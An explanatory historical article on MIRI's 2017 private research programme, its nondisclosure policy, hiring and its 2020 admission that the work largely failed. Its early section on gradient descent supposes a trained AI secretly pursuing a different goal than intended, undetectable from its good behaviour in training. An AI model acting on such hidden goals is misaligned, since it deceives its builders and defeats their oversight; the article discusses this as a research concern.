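# MIRI's 2020 report that its private research programme had failed, and its part in the pessimism that followed

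## MIRI and the alignment problem before 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of machines smarter than people. In 2017 it began a new line of technical research, and from 2018 it kept most of its results private. In December 2020 it reported that the new research had largely failed. Over the next eighteen months its leaders published very pessimistic assessments of humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI.

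Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky looked into the question and concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who cared about the subject. In 2013, according to the history on its website, it took its present name and moved to foundational mathematics. It was never large, spending roughly $1.9 million in 2017 and a little over $7.4 million in 2020.

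Five people at MIRI matter to this history. Yudkowsky was its senior research fellow and sat on its board. When MIRI made him chair in 2023, it said the title reflected the influence his views already had on its strategy. Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer, was executive director from June 2015 until 2023 and also did research. Benya Fallenstein, a mathematician, joined the research team in 2014, according to MIRI's *Our Team*, and about a year later began work that led to part of the 2017 programme. Malo Bourgon became chief operating officer in March 2016, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and succeeded Soares as head of MIRI in 2023. Rob Bensinger handled research communications, and in late 2021 he put together the series of conversations in which MIRI's leaders debated their pessimism with other researchers.

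### Alignment and gradient descent

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work people can do. Alignment is the problem of making a very capable AI reliably pursue what its builders intend.

Most modern AI is trained by a procedure called gradient descent. An engineer sets up a neural network, which is a very long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and feeds it an example. The computer measures the error in the output, uses calculus to find which direction to change each number to reduce that error, and shifts all the numbers slightly that way. It repeats this with more examples until the network does its job well, but the finished numbers come with no explanation of how the network does it.

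MIRI thought this was a bad way to reach AGI. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that an AGI based on principles like those of current systems would be "too opaque to align in practice", even if researchers greatly improved the robustness of those systems. He drew an analogy with evolution. Natural selection kept whatever genes spread, without any plan, and eventually produced human brains. Those brains pursue things that used to go along with spreading genes, rather than the spreading itself, and people now satisfy those aims with ice cream and video games, and use birth control. Soares feared that "huge amounts of gradient descent" would likewise produce a system that internally pursues a different target from the one its builders trained for, because the two merely coincided during training.

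This is dangerous because builders cannot read the network to check which target the system has. They can only go by its behaviour, and in training both kinds of system behave well. Soares saw no reason to fear a takeover by Deep Blue or AlphaGo, the programs that beat the world's best players at chess and Go. They reasoned about a board and not about the world, and he thought this made them safe in that respect however much computing power they had.

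The comparison with evolution shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often it would. It is also imperfect in at least one respect, because engineers choose their training examples and can try to look inside the result, while natural selection did neither. Soares did not offer the comparison as a proof, and wrote that he was still confused about what it would take to aim a powerful optimiser at a chosen task and that no one could yet name the alignment problem precisely.

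### Agent foundations and logical induction

MIRI set out to remove that confusion. Fallenstein and Soares wrote its first technical agenda, announced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, which opened a line of mathematical work that MIRI called agent foundations. Textbook models of a decision-maker put it outside its environment, like a player in front of a screen. A real AI would be part of the world it reasons about, and much smaller than that world. It would have to reason about itself and its successors, and its parts might work against each other. Agent foundations was an attempt to describe reasoning and choice under those conditions.

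The best-known result concerns a gap in probability theory, which handles ignorance about the world, such as how a coin landed, much better than ignorance about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the claim, φ, that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. By the laws of probability, if A implies B then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). If φ is true, it follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2 before doing any calculation. No person or computer is like that. A sensible reasoner with no time to compute the digit would put about 10% on φ, then change its mind after working the digit out. The question was what rules such a reasoner should follow in the meantime.

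Garrabrant and colleagues approached the problem by imagining a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false. The reasoner's probability for φ on day n, written ℙₙ(φ), is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems, and traders bet against the reasoner's prices. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can generate in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently). The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time.

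This condition rules out many persistent mistakes. Suppose the reasoner prices "this program outputs 3" at 70 cents and "this program outputs 4" at 60 cents. They cannot both be true, so a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1. If the reasoner kept making mistakes like this, the trader's winnings would grow without limit, so a logical inductor has to stop making them, often long before anyone has run the programs. Similarly, if the price of "this digit of π is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for digits too hard to compute, a trader who always sold would gain about 20 cents a share on average, so the price has to settle near 10 cents.

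The paper also contains an algorithm that meets the condition, with proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" because the algorithm wastes computing power, its guarantees apply only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they take effect, and it makes no decisions.

MIRI nonetheless counted this as a large success. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) rates MIRI's progress in the area that includes logical induction at 5 out of 5, or "sizable", for 2016 and at 2 for 2017. Soares explained in his 2018 post that a few years earlier MIRI could not write down any theory of how, even in principle, to give sane probabilities to mathematical facts, and now it could. MIRI called this kind of gain "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares granted that machine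 learning researchers did not use logical induction and said they were not supposed to. Yudkowsky compared the situation to that of a civilisation trying to land on the Moon before it has calculus or Newtonian mechanics. It would need the theory first, and that theory would not look like rocket design.

MIRI had some hope that logical induction would be of more direct use. Its announcement, *New paper* (2016), suggests that logical induction might lead to methods that do well in practice, as it says Ray Solomonoff's equally impractical theory of ideal prediction did. The announcement also gives an example closer to alignment, in which an AI learns what people want by watching them. If the AI assumes that people reason perfectly and sees someone play a losing chess move, it may conclude that the player wanted to lose. A formal model of a reasoner who has not yet worked out all the consequences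 of a move would help it avoid that mistake.

It is hard to say how much weight the top mark deserves, because Soares and Garrabrant, who awarded it, co-wrote the paper. Outside opinion was mixed. According to Timelines, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed, then $3.75 million over three years in October 2017, citing among its reasons a very positive review of *Logical Induction* by a machine learning researcher it thought outstanding. The review is good evidence that the mathematics was sound and interesting, but much weaker evidence that more results of this kind would lead to an aligned AGI. Soares claimed only that logical induction was a clue about one part of reasoning.

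In July 2016 MIRI announced a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", on problems closer to the AI that companies were building. In July 2017, after two researchers had left and a third had taken leave, MIRI announced that it would do relatively little work on the agenda.

### From a good future back to a research agenda

Why would an institute that expected catastrophe spend its time on theory? The fullest answer is in a fundraising post that MIRI (2017) put out on 1 December of that year. Its method was to start from the outcome it wanted, ask for the likeliest way that outcome could come about, and repeat the question until it reached something people could do now. The chain has eight steps:

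1. In the long run, humanity works out what the best future would be and brings it about. MIRI said little about what that future would contain, and thought that anyone who rushed to lock in a vision of it would get it badly wrong.
2. That takes a stable period in which people can gain the knowledge and judgement they need. They might also use it to solve alignment in full, for AGI that acts with complete autonomy.
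3. Before the stable period can start, the period of acute risk has to end. As long as AGI might destroy everything within a few decades, people will make irreversible decisions in a hurry.
4. To end it, someone needs a technology that removes the risk.
5. The likeliest way to get one soon enough is through early AGI that carries out limited tasks, automating a fairly small set of concrete problems in science and engineering.
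6. So someone has to build a "minimal aligned AGI". Minimal refers to the capabilities, which should be the least that will do the job, because MIRI expected every added capability to make alignment harder. The alignment itself should be as thorough as possible.
7. The project that builds it needs two things. One is a lead over its rivals, long enough to spend substantial time on safety, together with good security and a commitment to the common good. The other is a "strong white-boxed system understanding", meaning that the developers know how their system breaks problems down and what each part of it is working on.
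8. For that understanding to be possible, leading researchers have to steer early towards kinds of AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align.

MIRI placed its own research at the eighth step. That step was so important because the seventh sets a very demanding standard of understanding. Developers must be able to account for all the AGI-grade computation in their system, much as the makers of secure software can give a simple account of why it has no unforeseen holes. They must also state and check every basic assumption behind that account, and change the system only in ways that keep the account intact. MIRI did not expect most kinds of AGI to be alignable afterwards without delays of several years, and a project in a race would not have that time.

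Combined with the view that gradient descent produces systems no one can read, this leads almost directly to the need for a new technical foundation. If AGI arrives by gradient descent and stays opaque, the seventh step fails, and so do the six that depend on it. To avoid this, researchers can either learn to understand what gradient descent produces or find another way to build powerful AI. Soares allowed for the first option in a footnote to his 2018 post, where he wrote that the easiest path to an alignable AGI might also run through descendants of deep learning. The part of the 2017 programme that excited him most pursued the second.

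The chain describes what the world would most probably look like assuming things went well, so it is not a forecast. MIRI added that no existing project met the chain's conditions and that less likely routes to a good outcome also deserved resources. As in any long chain of reasoning, a doubtful step weakens every step that depends on it. Someone who thinks good evidence about a system's behaviour can substitute for a full account of its workings will reject the second half of step seven, and will then see much less urgency in step eight. Someone who thinks governments could stop the race does not need steps five to eight, and MIRI itself moved towards this view six years later.

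### Chronology

- **2014:** MIRI publishes its first technical agenda, on agent foundations.
- **2017:** In April, MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff now think AGI may come sooner than they had believed. MIRI starts the new research programme and hires its first engineers for it.
- **22 November 2018:** Soares describes the programme in outline and announces that most of MIRI's results will stay internal by default.
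- **21 December 2020:** Bourgon publishes MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), in which Soares writes that the part of the programme he had been most excited about has "largely failed".
- **November 2021 to June 2022:** MIRI releases its leaders' conversations with other alignment researchers, and on 5 June 2022 Yudkowsky publishes "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities".
- **2023:** MIRI makes policy and public communication its main work and seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon officially becomes chief executive in June.

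## The research MIRI began in 2017 and why it was kept private

MIRI first announced the new research in its April 2017 strategy post. It planned to spend that year on some safety research directions that were "very preliminary and exploratory", and to keep the work private until at least late 2017. In the autumn it would decide how much effort the directions deserved and whether to make any of them public. Soares gave a fuller account in a post on 22 November 2018, which several colleagues helped to write. He described the programme's aims and tools and MIRI's hopes for it, and explained why MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon.

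### Deconfusion

Like agent foundations, which MIRI continued alongside it, the programme aimed at deconfusion, which Soares defined as making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if someone subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to prove that 8 equals 0. Soares thought the best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. At twenty he could think about infinity without such confusion because he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and other later mathematicians had worked out.

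Cantor compared the sizes of two collections by pairing off their members. Suppose we add eight new objects to the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on forever. Everything has a partner, so the enlarged collection is the same size as the original, which is all that "8 plus infinity is infinity" means. Subtraction is different. If we remove every number above 8 from the counting numbers, eight remain, but if we remove every even number, infinitely many remain. Both times we have taken an infinite collection away from another of the same size, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer and we can't subtract infinity from both sides of an equation.

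Soares thought that people were still as confused about alignment as he had been about infinity at ten. For instance, he had a rough sense that some dangers arise only when an AI reasons about the real world, but he could not say what reasoning about the real world means. It cannot mean that the AI considers the literal truth about the universe as one of its hypotheses, because ancient people reasoned well without any notion of physical equations. Perhaps it means that the AI builds a small internal model of reality, but that does not explain why a hunter-gatherer's muddled picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused. He also hoped the research would clarify whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimisation goes on inside a system, which engineers would want to know if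 they were building an AI that should put only limited effort into its task.

Progress in making existing systems more robust can be measured, unlike progress in deconfusion. Suppose a program that recognises road signs misreads one in ten when someone has stuck tape on them, and an engineer retrains it until it misreads one in a hundred. The engineer can make this measurable improvement without any new idea of what recognising a sign means. Soares conceded that, for the moment, people had to judge MIRI's gains mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding could do. He and his colleagues relied on long-term models of which small feats indicate progress. This made the programme hard to assess even from the inside, since the main evidence that it was working was the researchers' own sense that they were less confused.

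### The three themes

The ideas came from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Soares grouped them under three themes.

In one line of research, MIRI looked for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" as an alternative to gradient descent. Gradient descent is a foundation because the same procedure can train a network to translate French, recognise faces or play Go, given different examples and a different error score. Soares wanted something that would apply as broadly, for some of the same reasons, and would produce systems that were transparent and alignable from the start, meaning that their makers could understand their workings well enough to aim them at a chosen task. He did not require the new method to compete with machine learning on computational efficiency, speed of development or ease of deployment. He admitted there were many "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed"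 ways to attempt this, but believed MIRI's had a chance.

Charlie Steiner doubted that a new foundation would help much with opacity. Steiner was commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post on the discussion site LessWrong that linked to the announcement. Steiner argued that any model that can recognise cats will be very complicated, whatever its type. Its makers might be able to arrange the complexity better, using parts about the size of a human thought, with many uses for each part and few connections between them. But Steiner noted that residual networks, a very successful design, work well because their design drops the assumption that each neuron is a logical unit on a human scale.

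This is a serious difficulty, because if most of what a capable system has learned is complicated in itself, a clean learning procedure will still produce a complicated result. MIRI could have replied that builders need to know what a system is aiming at, but not every detail of how it recognises a cat. Among other things, its researchers had to find out whether anyone could separate the two in practice.

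Another commenter, John Maxwell, thought MIRI was confusing itself with the word "optimisation". In machine learning it usually means finding the inputs that make a mathematical function as large or as small as possible. MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences, and Maxwell doubted that the two had much in common. They are different, but MIRI's main fear was that the first could produce the second. In the comparison with evolution, a process that selects genes by how well they spread produces people, who have aims of their own. A theory of one kind of optimisation would still not automatically be a theory of the other, so Maxwell's warning was useful for a project that hoped to find new foundations for "optimisation" in general.

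MIRI also looked for parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". The numbers in a neural network do not show where the system weighs evidence or forms a plan. Early AI researchers did not have this problem, because they wrote the knowledge in themselves, using symbols and rules such as "if it is a bird, it can probably fly". This approach, now called good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI), produced programs that were easy to read but worked badly in messy real-world situations. Soares wanted to avoid GOFAI without completely abandoning the kind of processing that neural networks do.

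The remaining theme was experiments on alignment problems "deeper than problems that have previously been put into computational environments". Soares did not name the problems, but he described the method, which was to build software that tested the researchers' intuitions, along with tools for repeating the process quickly. This was the largest change from agent foundations. A researcher may spend months trying to prove a hunch about how a system of interacting parts will behave, when a small program could have shown in an afternoon that it was wrong.

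### Why Haskell and type theory

All the new approaches used abstract theory to keep the researchers' reasoning about their software coherent. Soares said this was why they wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and often thought about that code in terms of type theory.

A type is a label for a kind of data, such as a whole number or a piece of text. Before a Haskell program runs, a program called a compiler checks that every part will receive the kind of data it expects. A reader can also learn much about what a function can do from the one line that declares its type, without looking at the rest of the function. Suppose a function takes a list of items of any type and returns a list of items of that same type. It can reorder, drop or repeat items, but it cannot add an item that was not in the original list, because it has no way to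 make one without knowing the type. Haskell's types also normally show whether a function can affect anything outside itself, for example by deleting a file or sending a message.

Type theory is the mathematics of such labels. In its stronger forms, a type can express a theorem. A program of that type is then a proof of the theorem, so type-checking the program also checks the proof. Soares told recruits they would get clear feedback on their work, because they could see whether their code passed the type checker or whether they had found a proof.

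The approach had an obvious appeal for people who wanted a strong understanding of an AGI's workings. Engineers could learn what each component of an AI can and cannot do from short, checkable statements, instead of inferring it from behaviour. But a compiler can only check a program against the types that someone has written down, so code that passes every check may still embody a mistaken idea of what optimisation is. No one knew how to write "pursues this task and has no other aims" as a type, and the hard part of the research was finding concepts clear enough to do so.

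### What MIRI hoped for

MIRI's goal was a principled understanding of alignable optimisation that it could explain to other AI researchers. Soares compared his colleagues' notes at the time to the journals of Michael Faraday, who discovered many facts about electricity and magnetism by following an intuition that he could convey only in hundreds of pages. In Soares's telling, James Clerk Maxwell then read Faraday and reduced this to three lines of mathematics. MIRI hoped to find a similarly short statement of its own ideas in time to give it to whoever was about to build AGI, though most of its staff did not expect alignment to compress nearly so well. Some hoped that the work would eventually lead to ways of addressing all the basic alignment problems for an AGI that carries out limited tasks, as opposed to one that acts with full autonomy.

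Soares called the research "blue sky" and guessed that most people outside MIRI would think it of academic interest only. He wrote that the new algorithms would not be recognising pictures of cats any time soon. A lack of products or competitive benchmark scores by 2020 would therefore not have counted as failure by MIRI's own standard.

A harder problem was that a new foundation for optimisation is worth most if the field has years left to adopt it. In April 2017 MIRI had written that if AGI came soon, it was more likely to resemble present machine learning systems. Soares likewise accepted that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the value of deconfusion would come from applying it directly to deep learning. The research was a reasonable bet on MIRI's own 2017 estimates, which gave a medium-to-high probability of no AGI by 2035, but the same post reported that senior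 staff were moving towards earlier dates.

MIRI's researchers were nonetheless confident in November 2018. When Fallenstein began the predecessor of this work about three years earlier, no one knew whether her intuitions would prove fruitful. Since then one line of inquiry had kept leading to another, and Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". He thought the work provided "its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did, meaning that a newcomer could more easily see what to do next. He was also pleased by unexpected connections with the older research. While working mainly on the new directions, he came across a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem.

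That problem concerns an AI deciding whether to hand over to a successor. Suppose both act only on what they can prove from the same axioms. To approve the successor, the AI would need to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent system of the usual kind can prove this about itself. The AI could therefore approve only successors with weaker axioms, and each generation could prove less than the one before. Soares promised a paper on his solution "soon. Or, at least, eventually." A solution would be real evidence that the researchers were thinking productively, but the problem belonged to the old agenda, and solving it would not show that anyone could replace gradient descent.

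### Hiring

MIRI's strongest practical hope was that it could now turn money into research by hiring. Its agent foundations work had needed what Soares called a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, whose research taste had to match MIRI's extremely closely. For the new work, he wanted people about as good as Google's better programmers, and they would not need a PhD, a machine learning background or any research experience.

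MIRI had the money to pay new staff. According to its *2017 in review* (2018), it raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total, with about 42% coming in cryptocurrency during that year's boom. Its research hires in 2017 included Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. It also held trials for software engineers that summer, which led to a hire. In its November 2018 fundraising post, MIRI (2018) said it had aimed to add ten research staff over 2018 and 2019. It had added two so far and still considered ten "doable (though ambitious)". It expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018 and $4.8 million in 2019.

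The best-known recruit was Edward Kmett, who maintains a large share of the libraries that Haskell programmers rely on and is famous among them for popularising "lenses", a way of describing and changing parts of a larger data structure. MIRI (2018) announced his arrival six days after Soares's post, with initial funding from Jaan Tallinn, a long-time donor, and used the announcement to appeal to other functional programmers. MIRI believed that future engineers would be held back by a lack of transparency in the building blocks of AI, and that functional programmers were particularly well suited to working on this. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced that James Payor had also joined. He had studied mathematics and computer science at MIT, won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics and spent three years at a software startup.

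Kmett's work at MIRI was mostly separate from the 2017 programme. He came to build a new programming language and tools for writing very complex programs with known desirable properties. MIRI said that this research was independent of the directions Soares had described and outside its core focus, so its later verdict on the 2017 programme mostly does not apply to his project. After about sixteen months, Kmett wrote that he worked "around the edges". Some of his projects did not seem to work behind closed doors because they needed a lot of outside feedback, and he sometimes helped "behind the curtain" when a private project came close to something he knew about. He later became head of software at Groq, which makes hardware for running AI.

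MIRI met many other programmers through "AI Risk for Computer Scientists", a series of four-and-a-half-day workshops it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. One candidate, Arthur, described in *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI* how he did a paid two-day programming project and attended a workshop, after which MIRI decided not to go ahead. His recruiter, Buck Shlegeris, replied that Arthur was a very good programmer who had done well on the project, but that he didn't have enough background in AI safety to be a good fit immediately. This is only one case, but it suggests that hiring was difficult partly because MIRI wanted excellent programmers who had also thought a good deal about the problem it was working on.

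### What MIRI published about the work and what it withheld

MIRI published the broad aims of the programme, the names of the three people whose ideas it began with, its working methods and its programming language. It withheld the candidate algorithms, the experiments and their results. Soares also did not say how many people worked on each theme, or what outcome would lead MIRI to give one up. The hiring announcements do not provide the staff numbers, because new members of the research team could work on the new directions, on agent foundations or, like Kmett, on something else.

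MIRI scored its 2017 progress in public research from 1 to 5 in decision theory, in models of a world that contains the reasoner, and in trust between an agent and its successors. It published the scores beside the predictions it had made that March. For the last area, it had predicted 1 and gave itself 4. MIRI chose the scores itself, but readers could check them against the results. The review has no scores for the private research directions, so outsiders had only Soares's general description of their progress.

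### Nondisclosed by default

MIRI's "nondisclosed-by-default" rule kept most results inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Scientists usually publish unless they have a reason not to. MIRI had been moving away from that practice since early 2017, and its plan to keep the exploratory work private until late that year had become a standing policy. MIRI still published agent foundations research, including an introduction to the subject by Garrabrant and Demski.

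Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent research organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings because of worries about human-level AI. Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about its consequences. OpenAI said in its own charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in future.

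Soares gave five reasons for the policy:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of catastrophe.
2. Its half-confused early thoughts would not be much use to a wider group of people, just as Faraday's journals were much less useful than Maxwell's equations.
3. Researchers would reach the critical insights sooner if they concentrated on research instead of explanation, and did not feel pressure to justify their intuitions to a wide audience.
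4. Insights about alignment might also help people to build more capable AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
5. Even when the worry turned out to be silly, it was better to examine it before telling the world than before telling a colleague.

He added that he was explaining how he saw the decision, not giving an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to do the same.

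MIRI became more concerned that publishing wasted time. In April 2017 it listed the effort of writing papers as one factor in its decision, but said that the benefits of the writing process and the papers themselves would often outweigh that effort. By late 2018 Soares gave the effort much more weight. He kept finding that people who had read MIRI's papers deeply misunderstood them, and concluded that these readers were not getting much out of them. He also thought that deconfusion tends to come from small groups and spreads quickly once the concepts are clear, so there was no point in pushing the ideas on anyone too early. MIRI's earlier remark is still a fair objection to the later policy, because writing for strangers forces researchers to find out whether their ideas make sense, which matters more than usual in research whose purpose is to stop talking nonsense.

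### Two kinds of discovery

MIRI feared helping people to build dangerous AI, even though it did not expect its algorithms to recognise a cat. Soares explained this fear with two discoveries from mathematics. One makes calculations safer without making them more powerful, and the other eventually did both.

The safe example is interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with small errors, and measurements add larger ones. Suppose a measurement gives 4, but the true value could be anything from 3.9 to 4.1. Ordinary arithmetic takes the square root of 4 and returns 2, without any warning about the uncertainty. Interval arithmetic works with both ends of the range. The square root of 3.9 is about 1.9748 and the square root of 4.1 is about 2.0248. Rounding the lower figure down and the upper one up gives

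√[3.9, 4.1] ⊆ [1.974, 2.025],

so the true answer must lie between 1.974 and 2.025. If a later step squares the result, the range becomes roughly [3.896, 4.101], a little wider than the one at the start, because the method has kept account of its own rounding.

Inventing this method took careful thought about errors, and it gives a guarantee that ordinary arithmetic lacks. It also takes more work, with two square roots here instead of one. No one will use it to build a faster computer or a cleverer AI. Soares wrote that if MIRI's discoveries were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible once they were reasonably easy to communicate, so that the people building AI would adopt them.

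Probability theory is the other example. Probability and statistics were central to how people discovered machine learning, even though probability theory alone can't classify a picture and a programmer can build a network that tells cats from dogs without thinking much about probability. One common way of training a classifier uses a principle called maximum likelihood, which the statistician Ronald Fisher developed in the early twentieth century, long before anyone could use it to train a network on pictures. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 to "cat" for a picture of a cat and 0.8 to "dog" for a picture of a dog. If the two judgements are independent, it gives the correct pair of labels a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Training adjusts the network to raise this figure, for example to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. In practice, engineers use the negative of its logarithm as the error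 score and reduce it by gradient descent, in this case from about 0.33 to 0.16.

Soares did not know which of these MIRI's work would resemble, and thought it very difficult to tell in advance what a given insight might lead to. He therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time. The first theme gave him some reason to worry, since a method of optimisation as general as gradient descent would interest anyone who wanted to build a capable system. But the research would be dangerous only if it went very well and others then made a slow method competitive. Soares planned for this case because MIRI also expected to do most of its good if the research succeeded.

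He granted that the worry mattered less if AGI was close, because a new theory would have little time to influence how people built it. But staff disagreed about timelines, and he was unwilling to adopt a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

### Walls inside researchers' heads

Soares also worried that caution was limiting how the researchers thought. Many at MIRI, including him, noticed that they flinched away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. By trying to have only ideas that would be safe to publish, they were ruling out all the ones that were only probably safe, and perhaps most of the deep ones. MIRI tried retreats and designated rooms where everyone knew that nothing would be shared further without a long process. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and brainstormed more widely.

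David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing some defences in public in case they give an attacker ideas. He agreed that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one says is a real burden. The observation is believable, but it rests on researchers' accounts of their own thinking, and MIRI did not report whether the closed sessions led to better results. Soares also wrote that MIRI encouraged its staff to take a conservative attitude to security, so the fear of publishing dangerous ideas was partly MIRI's own creation.

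There is some evidence that MIRI's researchers also kept secrets from one another. Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that during her last period there many researchers had secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She wrote that she and others were told not to ask one another what they were working on, in case the answer revealed that a project was secret. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood or misconstrued on a few claims. His examples did not include this one.

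Taylor's account is one person's memory of a period that ended a year before the formal policy, and practice may have changed by then. If practice had not changed, Taylor's account would undermine Soares's fifth reason, that researchers could share ideas freely inside MIRI and leave the question of safety for later.

### The costs and the objections

Soares listed the policy's drawbacks and called them substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers. It would do less to speed up the work of people elsewhere and would get less feedback from them. Donors would have less information, so money would be harder to raise. Keeping secrets would also cause social problems and extra administration. Soares hoped to offset some of the harm to recruitment and was not very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he expected the other drawbacks to take full effect. He still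 thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably on balance.

Keeping the research private did not visibly hurt donations at first. In the five-week campaign that ended on 31 December 2018, MIRI raised $951,817 from 348 donors, well above its main target of $500,000 but short of the $1.2 million it had set for faster growth. These donors had known MIRI's published work for years, and they gave within weeks of the announcement. A longer period of secrecy could have affected them differently.

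The most serious loss from keeping the research private was probably outside feedback. Soares was asking a small group to find new foundations for a large field, and outsiders often notice that an idea is old or flawed. He mentioned this loss and expected it, but did not discuss how MIRI would make up for it.

Commenters on LessWrong raised other drawbacks. Donald Hobson thought Soares had overlooked people who were not yet researchers. A bright student who might join MIRI in five years would want to read its work now, to learn the subject and find out whether they were suited to it. Hobson suggested posting rough notes once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident that the notes were safe. Such a student could find plenty to read on agent foundations, including exercises that Garrabrant had just released, but not on the new directions.

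A commenter called TurnTrout was planning a dissertation on AI systems with limited effects on the world, and feared that it would duplicate insights about optimisation that MIRI already had. TurnTrout nevertheless understood the reasons for the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Soares had acknowledged that the policy damaged collaboration with people outside MIRI who were working on the same problems. He called this "a real cost and not worth dismissing", but could only suggest that they get in touch or consider joining.

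Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad strategy for outreach and for building the field of alignment research, but quite sensible for an institute that had chosen to do only research for the next few years. This was close to Soares's own defence. Soares believed that most work motivated by worry about AGI was already outreach and field-building, and that MIRI would do more good by attacking the problem directly. No one from MIRI replied in the discussion.

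John Maxwell, the commenter who had objected to MIRI's use of "optimisation", also argued for having several independent teams. He quoted an account of NASA giving the same specification to three separate groups of programmers and running all three programs together, with a majority vote when they disagreed. Each program will have bugs, but probably not in the same place. Teams working on AI safety might likewise have different blind spots, and someone could then combine their approaches or choose the best. Secrecy helps keep teams independent, but no one outside MIRI could combine its approach with another, or compare the two, without seeing it.

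## What "largely failed" meant in December 2020

### A mixed report in December 2019

In December 2019, about a year after describing the private research programme, Soares told MIRI's donors that progress that year had been "slower than expected" but felt steady to him (MIRI, 2019). He wrote that he felt less confused each week. Typically, he and his colleagues would get stuck on something they wanted to do, stare at the difficulty for hours, and then realise they had been thinking about some part of it wrongly.

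The researchers sometimes found that one piece of mathematics was the right tool for several problems that had looked unrelated. Soares's example was order theory, which studies ways of ordering things, such as numbers by size, collections by which is part of which, and the steps of a project by which has to come first. A mathematician can prove a fact once that holds for all three. When the researchers noticed a connection like this, their ideas became simpler and they could think a little better about a problem they cared about.

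Soares hoped that enough of this would give them a basis for exciting results on the central obstacles to alignment. He had expected such results sooner, so he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusion and strengthening his frameworks. He still expected the results "reasonably soon", and noted that in this kind of research years often pass between sizeable results, which may then come in quick succession.

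Soares's forecast of exciting results was the closest thing to a public test of the programme, but he did not give a date or say what would count as an exciting result.

MIRI kept expanding. It had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021 and to hold ten workshops for programmers in 2020, up from eight. MIRI was still optimistic that more researcher hours would speed up the work.

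### Soares's verdict

In the December 2020 update, which Bourgon wrote, MIRI (2020) reported "limited progress" in the research that had most excited its leaders. Bourgon then quoted a statement from Soares, who had been most excited about a private attempt to develop "new pragmatically-feasible foundations for alignable AI" that did not rely on gradient descent. Feasibility was a demanding requirement, since MIRI's best-known earlier result, logical induction, was far too slow to use.

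Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed" and explained that "neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope in it" to keep their main efforts there.

By this test, whether a project has failed depends on what two people expect from it and on what else they could do with their time. The leaders of a project with a one-in-twenty chance of success might sensibly continue if their next best idea had a one-in-a-hundred chance, and stop if it had a one-in-five chance. Soares did not give any odds.

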